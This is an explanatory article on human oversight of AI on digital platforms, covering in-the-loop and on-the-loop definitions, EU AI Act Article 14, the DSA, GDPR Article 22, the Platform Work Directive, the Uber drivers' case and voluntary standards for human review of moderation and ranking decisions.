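# Human oversight and governance standards for AI on digital platforms

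## What human oversight of AI on platforms means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and to step in when it goes wrong. This is difficult on digital platforms (social networks, marketplaces, app stores and chatbot services) because the AI handles far more posts, listings and conversations than the staff could read, and most of its decisions take effect before any employee has seen them. Governance standards are binding or voluntary rules for how a platform should organise that oversight and what it should tell the public.

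### Four uses of AI on platforms

The most familiar use of AI on platforms is judging content and accounts. Someone posts a beach photograph, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) scores it as nudity, and the platform removes it or passes it to a moderator. Similar programs suspend marketplace sellers whose sales look fraudulent. People harmed by a wrong decision of this kind usually know about it and can complain.

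Ranking is harder to see. When a user opens a video app, a program has already ranked the clips, and it ranks them again the next time. A musician whose clips have moved down in users' feeds may never find out, and has no single decision to appeal.

Platforms also use AI to answer users' questions, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, and to generate images from their descriptions. The output does not exist until the user asks for it, and often nobody else sees it. More recently, AI has begun to act for users. For example, an assistant might order a pair of shoes or change the email address on a locked account to let its owner back in. Mistakes in these tasks have effects outside the conversation, such as giving a thief access to the account or wrongly charging the user's card.

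### A working definition

The definition of human oversight that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give in *Keeping an Eye on AI* fits all four uses, although they wrote it for high-risk systems and tried it out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The work is often distributed across an organisation. Its effectiveness depends on whether harms become less likely and less severe.

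Because oversight is deliberate, it needs people who are assigned to the role, trained for it and given a place in the organisation. An engineer who happens to notice a strange removal while testing something else has helped the platform but has not exercised oversight.

Oversight on large platforms would have to be "distributed" in any case. A moderator looks at single posts, a specialist takes the borderline ones, developers track the classifier's behaviour over months, and a compliance officer checks that they all share information. However, when Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles in their hiring example, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

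In this definition, monitoring means observing the system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. A chart of daily removals is not monitoring unless someone has decided what number would be bad. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or retraining the system. The overseer must understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. A moderator who recognises a wrongful suspension but cannot lift it meets only the first of these requirements.

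Gaube and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "effective" oversight, each harder to achieve than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as when a support employee takes over a conversation from a chatbot. In error detection, the overseer must spot an inadequate output that the system has presented as normal. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This means the overseer must reverse the AI's wrong decisions without also reversing correct ones, such as the removal of posts that deserved it.

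### Three layers, and what "the loop" means

The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. For example, a moderator can cut off a livestream that a classifier has flagged. Systemic oversight deals with totals and trends. A platform's policy team might notice that the nudity classifier keeps removing medical images and have the developers retrain it. In compliance oversight, staff check the system against laws and contracts and can require changes. A compliance officer who finds that suspended sellers receive notices that give no reason can order a new template. The layers inform one another, so a moderator who sees the same mistake ten times in a shift should be able to report it to the people who can change the classifier.

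Companies and legislators more often speak of a "human in the loop" or a "human on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first phrase to three fields that used it differently. In aviation it meant a person who prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning a person whose input helps to train the model. By 2019 an expert group had included both phrases, along with "human-in-command", in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* as ways to achieve oversight. The phrases are still used loosely. The online reference entry *Human Agency and Oversight* explains "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision, so a system would qualify even if people could veto every decision but never did.

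Baum and Laux (2026) apply a stricter test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. With the assistant that changes email addresses on locked accounts, a gate means that each change waits until an employee approves it, and a switch means that the change goes through after an hour unless an employee objects. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 places these arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second only gave the machine slightly more authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role has changed in kind. For example, if a night shift is too short-staffed to review requests, honest users stay locked out until morning under the gate,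 while thieves' requests succeed under the switch.

They then divide the on-the-loop position by timing. Synchronous overseers can act before an individual output takes effect. Asynchronous overseers review outputs afterwards and can change only later behaviour, and anticipatory overseers set boundaries in advance. These three types match the three layers approximately, but closely enough to be useful.

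| Position | If the person does nothing | Platform example | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The decision does not take effect | An employee must approve each change of account email | Real-time |
| On the loop, synchronous | The decision takes effect | A moderator watches flagged livestreams and can cut one off | Real-time |
| On the loop, asynchronous | The system goes on behaving as before | A team reads a weekly sample of chatbot conversations and orders corrections | Systemic or compliance |
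| On the loop, anticipatory | The system runs within its existing boundaries | Staff set a spending cap for a shopping assistant and revise it from experience | Systemic or compliance |

The length of a delay does not determine which row applies. A marketplace that holds new listings overnight until staff have reviewed them still has real-time oversight, because nothing has reached a buyer yet. The first two rows almost never apply to ranking, because nobody can approve the order of a feed that changes whenever a user opens the app. People can oversee ranking mainly by checking its aggregate results and setting limits on it. A platform that promises a human in the loop for "its AI" could therefore keep that promise for account recovery but hardly for the feed.

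Baum and Laux draw a further conclusion that runs against common usage: oversight in the proper sense belongs to the on-the-loop position. Their overseer is someone systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene where necessary, so that the risks fall substantially. A person who must click "approve" on every case is a part of the process, and one who clicks out of routine supplies no oversight at all, however indispensable the click. Gaube and colleagues are more relaxed. They count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as a real-time overseer, and they let one person both do the task and oversee it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Baum and Laux also allow the double role and object mainly to relying on it. Their remedy is to place an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, which on a platform could be a team outside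 the moderation queue that re-examines what the moderators decided. (Both men are also among the authors of *Keeping an Eye on AI*, so where the two papers agree, the agreement is not independent support.)

The same reasoning applies to AI that acts for users. When a shopping assistant asks its user to confirm a purchase, the user is in the loop in the strictest sense, because no order is placed without their approval. However, nobody has assigned or trained the user to oversee the assistant, and the user cannot see how it behaves with other customers. The confirmation is a sensible safeguard, but a platform that presents it as its human oversight is leaving that oversight to the customer.

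Chatbots hold too many conversations for people to watch live, so human oversight will probably mean reviewing them afterwards. In a field study of this kind of review, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor read anonymised conversation logs and gave structured feedback on at least five conversations a week. The research team used this feedback to update the model only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before exposing students to changes based on it. The tutors found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their interventions mattered. A redesigned interface made the work less monotonous and isolating, but the tutors remained unsure of their effect. Faas and colleagues conclude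 that no interface could fix this, because the oversight itself lacked a link between intervention and effect. Eight tutors on one university course are not representative of a platform's workforce, but the study shows that people can monitor diligently in assigned roles and still hardly intervene, which is also part of the definition of oversight.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses two terms to distinguish real review from nominal review. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when a person actively helps improve the system's decisions, and has the power and position to do so, rather than completing a formality. Oversight is "effective" when that involvement has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm or making outcomes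 fairer. The EDPS applies both terms to real-time oversight and does not offer them as a legal interpretation. The definitions overlap because both mention better decisions, but "meaningful" mostly concerns the reviewer's situation and conduct, while "effective" concerns what happens to the people affected by the decisions.

Human review can be meaningful and still fail to help some of the users harmed by a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a platform gives its moderators ample time, good information and full authority to reverse removals, but sends them only posts that the classifier labels with low confidence. The moderators never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence, so their review does not help the users harmed by those mistakes.

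Much real moderation may fall short of this. The EDPS describes outsourced moderators who must assess flagged media within seconds, often without mental health support for the violent material they see. Giving reviewers formal authority does not solve the problem. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices and could in theory override them, but many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. Even reviewers with enough time may lean towards the machine's suggestion, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

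### What governance standards cover

Oversight rules fall into three categories: limits, disclosure and proof. Some are binding, including those in the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which governs online intermediaries. Others are voluntary and come from standards bodies and the companies themselves.

Limits are written rules on what an AI feature may say or do and which actions need a person's approval. For example, a shopping assistant may be allowed to spend up to a set sum, and a support assistant may be allowed to explain how account recovery works but not to complete it alone. Baum and Laux count setting such limits as anticipatory oversight if people monitor how the system behaves and revise the limits accordingly. If nobody can revisit a limit during the system's life, they consider it only design.

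Disclosure means telling users and the public when they are talking to a machine, why a post was removed, and how many removals were automatic. The EDPS describes a more demanding proposal by Laux, under which institutions would disclose whether their human oversight is genuine or merely symbolic, whether the overseers themselves rely on AI, and how well the overseers perform in tests.

Proof consists of records, tests and audits showing that oversight took place and worked. It is the least settled of the three. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standard frameworks and metrics to assess oversight. Gaube and colleagues concede that compliance criteria are hard to put into practice and that ordinary evaluation methods may not be enough.

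Proof is needed because outsiders can see that a platform claims human review but not what the reviewer did. A notice that a person checked the case reads the same whether that person studied it for ten minutes or pressed a key. Aggregate figures can also be ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS points out that such a figure may mean that the tool deserves trust or that officers have stopped judging for themselves. Reviewers may also hand the work to AI. In an opinion article, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. The account is second-hand, and those contractors were helping to train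 models, not deciding users' appeals. But a log that recorded only "graded by a human" would not have shown that they had started using AI.

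## Which laws and standards ask for it

The rules on human oversight of a platform's AI systems depend on what each system decides, whom it affects and how many people use the service. No single law requires oversight of every system. A social network's feed, its nudity classifier and the software that screens its job applicants may come under three different sets of rules.

The most cited rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which describes in some detail what a human overseer must be able to do. However, it does not cover most of the AI that platforms run.

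### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 is mainly a design rule. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the company could reasonably have foreseen. The company that develops the system (the "provider") can build in safeguards or specify them for the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"). How extensive the safeguards are should depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

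Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand what it can and cannot do well enough to notice when it behaves strangely, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For example, if a job platform uses AI to rank applicants for an employer, the recruiter should be able to tell what a low score reflects, interview a candidate whom the software ranked last, and switch the ranking off if it starts to favour one university.

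None of this requires a person to approve each decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch usually satisfies Article 14, and a gate is required only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Staffing is covered by a separate provision, Article 26(2), which the reference page *EU AI Act human oversight* explains makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

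All of this applies only to high-risk systems. Some are products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts, or safety components of those products. The rest have a purpose listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list has no entry for moderating content, ranking a feed or holding a general conversation. A classifier that wrongly removes thousands of photographs by cancer patients is therefore not high-risk, and neither is the program that determines how many people hear a musician's new song.

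Platforms do run some of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that target job advertisements at particular users and those that score customers' creditworthiness. A marketplace might score customers this way before offering payment in instalments. The credit-scoring entry exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so a program that looks for fraudulent sellers is probably not high-risk. Annex III also exempts biometric verification, so a selfie check that only confirms that a locked-out user owns the account is not high-risk either.

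The high-risk list includes AI intended to influence an election or voting behaviour, provided that people are directly exposed to its output. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) interpret "intended" narrowly. A general recommender that also shows political posts does not count, even though it may sway opinions. Nor does a general chatbot that refuses to give voting advice or offers only neutral information, such as the date of the vote. AI that targets political advertisements, a campaign's persuasive chatbot and an app that matches voters to parties all count, whether or not they change any votes.

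The status of general chatbots without such safeguards is therefore uncertain. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy interprets the draft to mean that a chatbot with no safeguard against answering election questions can count as a voting-advice tool. It complains that the draft buries this point instead of making it a clear rule. It also wants a separate entry for recommenders that a platform has specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, chatbot companies should check their marketing, because under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system's intended purpose depends partly on what the provider's sales material promises.

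Annex III overlaps with platforms most clearly on work. It covers AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour, monitors their performance or makes decisions about ending a working relationship. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *Employment Spotlight* that the draft guidelines extend this to freelancers and platform workers. Software that gives the best deliveries to couriers with the best records, or that removes couriers from the platform, would therefore be high-risk.

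But nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The stated reasons for the postponement include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes how legislators separated the law from a larger package so that it could take effect before the original deadline.

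If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules also apply only once its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A delivery company could in theory keep an old dispatch system outside Article 14 for years by not changing its design. Few platforms go that long without changing their software, but there are likely to be disputes about which changes are significant.

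### The Digital Services Act, and ChatGPT under it

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to moderation and ranking, and the AI Act leaves the DSA's rules on the liability of online intermediaries untouched. Under the DSA, a platform may let a classifier remove a post without human review, but it must then send the user a statement of reasons. A person must be involved only if the user complains. Article 20 then requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which may not rest solely on automated means. Small companies are exempt from Article 20 unless their service is among the very largest.

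Article 14 of the DSA requires services to describe their moderation in their terms and conditions, including any use of algorithms and human review. Platforms must also explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and the largest must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour). A platform could meet both recommender requirements without assigning anyone to monitor what its feed promotes.

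The purpose of human involvement under the law may partly explain this. In *Platforms on the hook*, Vargas Penagos (2025) reviews the reasons that courts, scholars and human rights bodies have given for involving people in moderation, which range from correcting errors to protecting human dignity and having someone to hold responsible. He cites Griffin and Stallman's argument that the most relevant aims under the DSA are to improve the system and to give users decisions they can understand. They see no need for a person whose only function is to take the blame, because the DSA already has separate rules on liability and regulatory oversight. A law with these aims can reasonably concentrate human review on contested decisions. However, users who never complain, perhaps because they do not know that they can, get no benefit from this review.

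The DSA's heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to this group as a "very large online search engine". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users, about three and a half times the threshold. The Commission designated the discussion forum Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms the same day. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the number of designated services at 28.

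The three companies have until the end of December 2026 to comply and risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*. (A summary in MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, but this does not fit the four-month period that Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports.)

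The designation mainly adds systemic and compliance oversight. OpenAI will have to examine what the service does across millions of conversations, for example whether its answers about elections or self-harm create wider risks, and then let outsiders check this work. The designation doesn't require anyone to read individual conversations or approve answers. Because the service is designated as a search engine, users also don't get the staff-supervised complaints procedure in Article 20, which applies to online platforms. Part of ChatGPT, such as a public catalogue of user-made chatbots, might separately qualify as a platform.

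Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the remaining questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service over the coming months. The designation does not make ChatGPT a high-risk system under the AI Act, because the two laws use different tests. Since 2 August 2026, however, the AI Act's transparency duties have required chatbots to make clear that they are machines (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

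### Data protection law and platform work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, covers far more kinds of AI than Article 14 of the AI Act, because whether it applies depends on the decision and its effects. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, describes it as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not object.

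The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may decide by machine alone if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. For example, if a marketplace's software automatically suspends a trader because this is necessary for the contract, the trader can insist that an employee review the case.

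A platform must therefore determine which of its decisions are significant. These include decisions that seriously affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018. Closing the account through which someone earns a living would almost certainly qualify, while removing one holiday photograph rarely would.

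Article 22 of the GDPR can cover ranking if a platform singles out one user. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied it to X, formerly Twitter, which had automatically reduced the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić used for his work. The article is much harder to apply to the ordinary ordering of a feed, which has many small effects but involves no identifiable decision about a person.

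Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would make it easier to justify automated decisions on the basis of a contract. This change is part of the larger package from which legislators took the AI amendments, and White & Case notes that the GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries must write into their national law by 2 December 2026, will give stronger protection to people who find work through platforms, such as drivers and couriers, whether or not they are employees. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the worker consents to an automated decision. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. At least every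 two years, platforms must evaluate how these systems affect workers. Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation and to a review, with a written reply within two weeks.

Another rule applies to independent bodies that settle disputes between consumers and traders, including disputes over online purchases. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that, under amendments from 2025, these bodies must tell the parties if they use automated means in the decision-making process, and either party can ask for human review of the outcome. If the outcome has legal effects and the body uses AI to interpret facts or apply the law, the AI system is also high-risk under the AI Act. A marketplace's own customer service is not such a body just because it handles refunds.

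### When a person's involvement counts

Several of these rules stop applying, or apply differently, once a person takes part in the decision. Companies therefore have an incentive to add a person who has no effect on the outcome, so lawmakers have had to define what counts as real involvement.

The 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities state that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be meaningful. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Review by a moderator who has the authority to reverse a suspension but sees only the risk score would probably not meet this standard, because the moderator cannot consider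 all the relevant data.

California's privacy regulations turn similar ideas into a definition. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they count a person as involved only if that person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. This wording is more useful than "meaningful" to someone designing a review process, because a manager could check each condition separately. However, the duties apply only to decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care, so they might help a freelance driver but not an ordinary user who loses a social media account. They begin on 1 January 2027 for businesses that already use such technology.

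The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 leaves more to judgment. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful. Failing the test also has milder consequences than in the EU, because UK law now generally permits solely automated decisions if people are informed and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter restrictions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

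These three tests concern the person at the end of the process, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA in December 2023 that an earlier step can also count as an automated decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and supplies the score to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked it for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only helped prepare the decision, which the bank made. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

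The same reasoning could apply to platforms. Suppose a marketplace buys fraud scores from an outside company, and its employees suspend nearly every seller who scores above 90. The employees may have full authority to override the score, so the marketplace might pass a test based only on authority. Under SCHUFA, however, the scoring company could already have made the decision by producing the score. How often employees override the score is then important evidence, although, as with the Spanish police officers who used VioGén, a low number does not prove that they stopped thinking.

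No test of meaningful human involvement requires the reviewer to be right or sets a minimum time for each case. Vargas Penagos describes a video of a Pakistani politician's speech that Meta's systems flagged 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Specialists then decided to leave it up, and Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation, agreed. Both reviewers may well have been competent and conscientious, and either decision could have counted as meaningful human involvement. A platform can therefore satisfy the law on involvement and still need to measure its reviewers' accuracy.

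### The Uber drivers' case

Amsterdam's Court of Appeal applied the test to a real review process in April 2023. The case was one of three that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs over software that managed, fined and dismissed them, as Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports. It concerned the dismissals of four Uber drivers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Investigation into Uber regarding automated individual decision-making*. Uber had told the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had committed fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that they lost a significant part of their income and that there had been no personal contact with them.

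The legal dispute was about Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. Metikoš explains that scholars had long disagreed over whether this right extends to every automated decision or only to those that Article 22 covers. The drivers therefore had a much stronger claim if they could show that software alone had dismissed them.

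Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to Personnel Today, it argued that the accounts had been flagged in "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had then reviewed them. Uber said two members of its risk team had to agree before it deactivated a driver. The district court had accepted this explanation in March 2021.

The Court of Appeal overturned that finding and held that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". One reason was that Uber had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, although the accusation was serious and their livelihood was at stake. The reviewers therefore didn't have the drivers' version of events to compare with the software's signals. Uber had also failed to explain the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, so the court had no basis for concluding that they could influence the outcome.

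Uber lost because it could not show that human review had made a difference. The court did not need to find that nobody had looked at the cases. A second employee did not help, since two people who rely on the same signals can approve the same mistake. The practical lesson for platforms is to let the accused person respond before the decision takes effect, and to record what the reviewer saw and knew and why they agreed with the software. Being able to cite cases where reviewers disagreed with the software would also help.

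The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, so that the drivers could challenge the decisions. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not done so for two drivers. The penalties came to €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case.

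One national ruling does not settle the law for the whole EU, and the two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review process. Still, the ruling may matter more once the Platform Work Directive applies. The directive requires a human to make the decision but does not specify how much thought that person must give it. A platform that assigns an employee to confirm the software's choice will probably face the same questions Uber did.

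### Voluntary standards

Binding law leaves large gaps, especially for ranking and general chatbots, and voluntary standards fill some of them. The newest from an intergovernmental body is the Council of Europe's *Online safety and empowerment of users and content creators* (2026), which its Committee of Ministers adopted on 8 April 2026 as Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)4. It is addressed to member states rather than directly to companies. It calls on governments to review their laws against a set of principles, and describes measures that platforms should take or governments should require. It calls for transparency about design choices, risk assessments that involve users and affected groups, and ways to obtain redress. It also warns repeatedly against disproportionate restrictions on speech, since a platform that fears penalties may remove too much. Governments are to report on their progress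 within four years.

The Santa Clara Principles come from civil society groups and deal specifically with content moderation. Their second version, from 2021, asks platforms to publish figures on what they remove, notify affected users and offer an appeal reviewed by a person or panel that took no part in the original decision. This review requirement is stricter than the DSA's, which calls for qualified supervision but does not expressly require a different reviewer. The principles also encourage platforms to publish data on the accuracy of their systems and to open them to outside auditors.

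Two general standards cover how organisations manage AI of any kind. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, and audit itself. An outside body can certify this management system, but certification does not establish that moderators catch a particular classifier's mistakes. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has no certificate. It recommends that organisations define and document their processes for human oversight, distinguish the roles of people and AI, and have a way to switch off a system that performs badly. A platform can use either standard to organise its work, but has to decide for itself which decisions need a reviewer.

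In September 2026 the heads of six American technology companies also signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a user whose account a platform has wrongly closed could not rely on it.

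Several of these instruments can apply to the same feature. If a delivery platform cuts off a courier today, the GDPR applies. From December 2026, national laws under the Platform Work Directive should also protect the courier, and from December 2027 the software may have to meet Article 14 of the AI Act. The feed of a video app is usually subject only to the DSA and any voluntary standards the company has adopted.

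| Instrument | Binding? | AI it covers | People | Limits | Disclosure | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list | Listed uses, such as hiring and managing workers | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | Use within the stated purpose | Instructions for deployers; notice to people affected by certain decisions | Logs, technical documentation and conformity assessment |
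| DSA | Yes | Moderation and ranking; the largest search engines, including ChatGPT | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | Published moderation rules; risk reduction by the largest services | Statements of reasons, ranking parameters and regular reports | Audits and data access for the largest services |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Human intervention where a contract or consent is the basis | Prohibition with three exceptions | Information about the logic of the decision | Company must be able to demonstrate compliance |
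| Platform Work Directive | Yes, through national law due by 2 December 2026 | Systems that monitor or manage platform workers | A person decides on suspensions and terminations | No processing of certain data, such as emotional state | Explanations and written reasons | Evaluation at least every two years |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Human intervention on request | Tighter rules for sensitive data | Information about the decision | Company must be able to demonstrate compliance |
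| California privacy regulations | Yes, from 1 January 2027 for existing uses | Technology that replaces people in decisions on finance, housing, education, work or health care | A reviewer who can interpret, analyse and change the result takes the decision outside the rules | Right to opt out, with exceptions | Notice before use and access to information | Risk assessments |
| CM/Rec(2026)4 | No, addressed to states | Online platforms in general | Redress for users | Proportionate measures against risks | Transparency about design choices | Governments report within four years |
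| Santa Clara Principles | No | Content moderation | Appeal to someone new to the case | Clear public rules | Notices and figures | Encouragement of outside audits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but certification is possible | Any AI the organisation includes | Assigned responsibilities | AI policy and treatment of risks | Information for users and other parties | Internal audits and optional certification |
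| NIST framework | No | Any AI | Defined and documented oversight | Documented uses and risk tolerance | Documentation of risks | Testing and measurement |
| White House accord | No | AI of the six signatories | Board committee | Internal controls | — | External auditor |

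## Deciding which AI decisions need a person

The law requires a person to be involved in only a few of a platform's decisions, such as suspending a courier or ruling on a complaint. The platform has to choose which of the rest need human review. Serious mistakes go unnoticed if it sends too few decisions to reviewers, but sending too many leaves them too little time to consider each one properly. The choice depends on how severe a mistake would be, whether the platform could reverse it, how many such decisions there are, how long they can wait, and how often the AI gets them wrong.

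### The five criteria

Severity is the harm a wrong decision would do. Removing a holiday photograph annoys the person who posted it, while leaving up a credible death threat endangers someone else, so a platform has to consider both wrongful action and wrongful inaction. Reach also matters. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that Meta's criteria for deciding which posts could skip human review included how likely a post was to represent a serious threat or go viral.

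The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* notes that people regard action against an account as more serious than action against a post, and a permanent penalty as more serious than a temporary one. It recommends that, ideally, human review be mandatory before a platform permanently bans an established account run by a person. Without the condition that a person runs the account, staff would have to review every spam account opened by a bot.

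Decisions can often be only partly reversed. A platform can restore a post in seconds, but not the audience it would have had on the day before an election. A member of Meta's Oversight Board writes in the Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that people with disabled accounts can lose their livelihood or all their photos and past messages. A platform can make some of these decisions easier to reverse by keeping the photos for a few months or suspending the account before banning it. However, Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) criticises the large gap between the penalties Meta does use, a ban on live broadcasting and the permanent loss of the account.

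How long a human review can take depends on what happens while the case waits. Meta's "cross-check" programme gives posts from influential accounts extra review before removal. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that rule-breaking posts stayed up for days during these reviews, when such posts spread fastest. Some stayed up for weeks or months because of backlogs. Meta later reported cutting the resolution time by 96% for 90% of the tasks in these queues. A platform can also change what happens during the wait, for example by hiding a suspected threat until someone has looked at it.

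A fast review queue only helps with cases that reach it. In the account ban decision, the Board agreed with Meta's permanent ban on a user who had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But Meta had not reviewed either picture promptly. Staff dealt with them only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, an option most users don't have.

A platform that uses an AI's known error rate to decide whether a person should review a decision has to use the rate for that type of decision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also puts its mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of all content posted, a much lower figure because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. The one in ten figure is the relevant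 one for deciding how many removals to review. However, it is an average over many rules and languages, and it does not count the violations that Meta missed.

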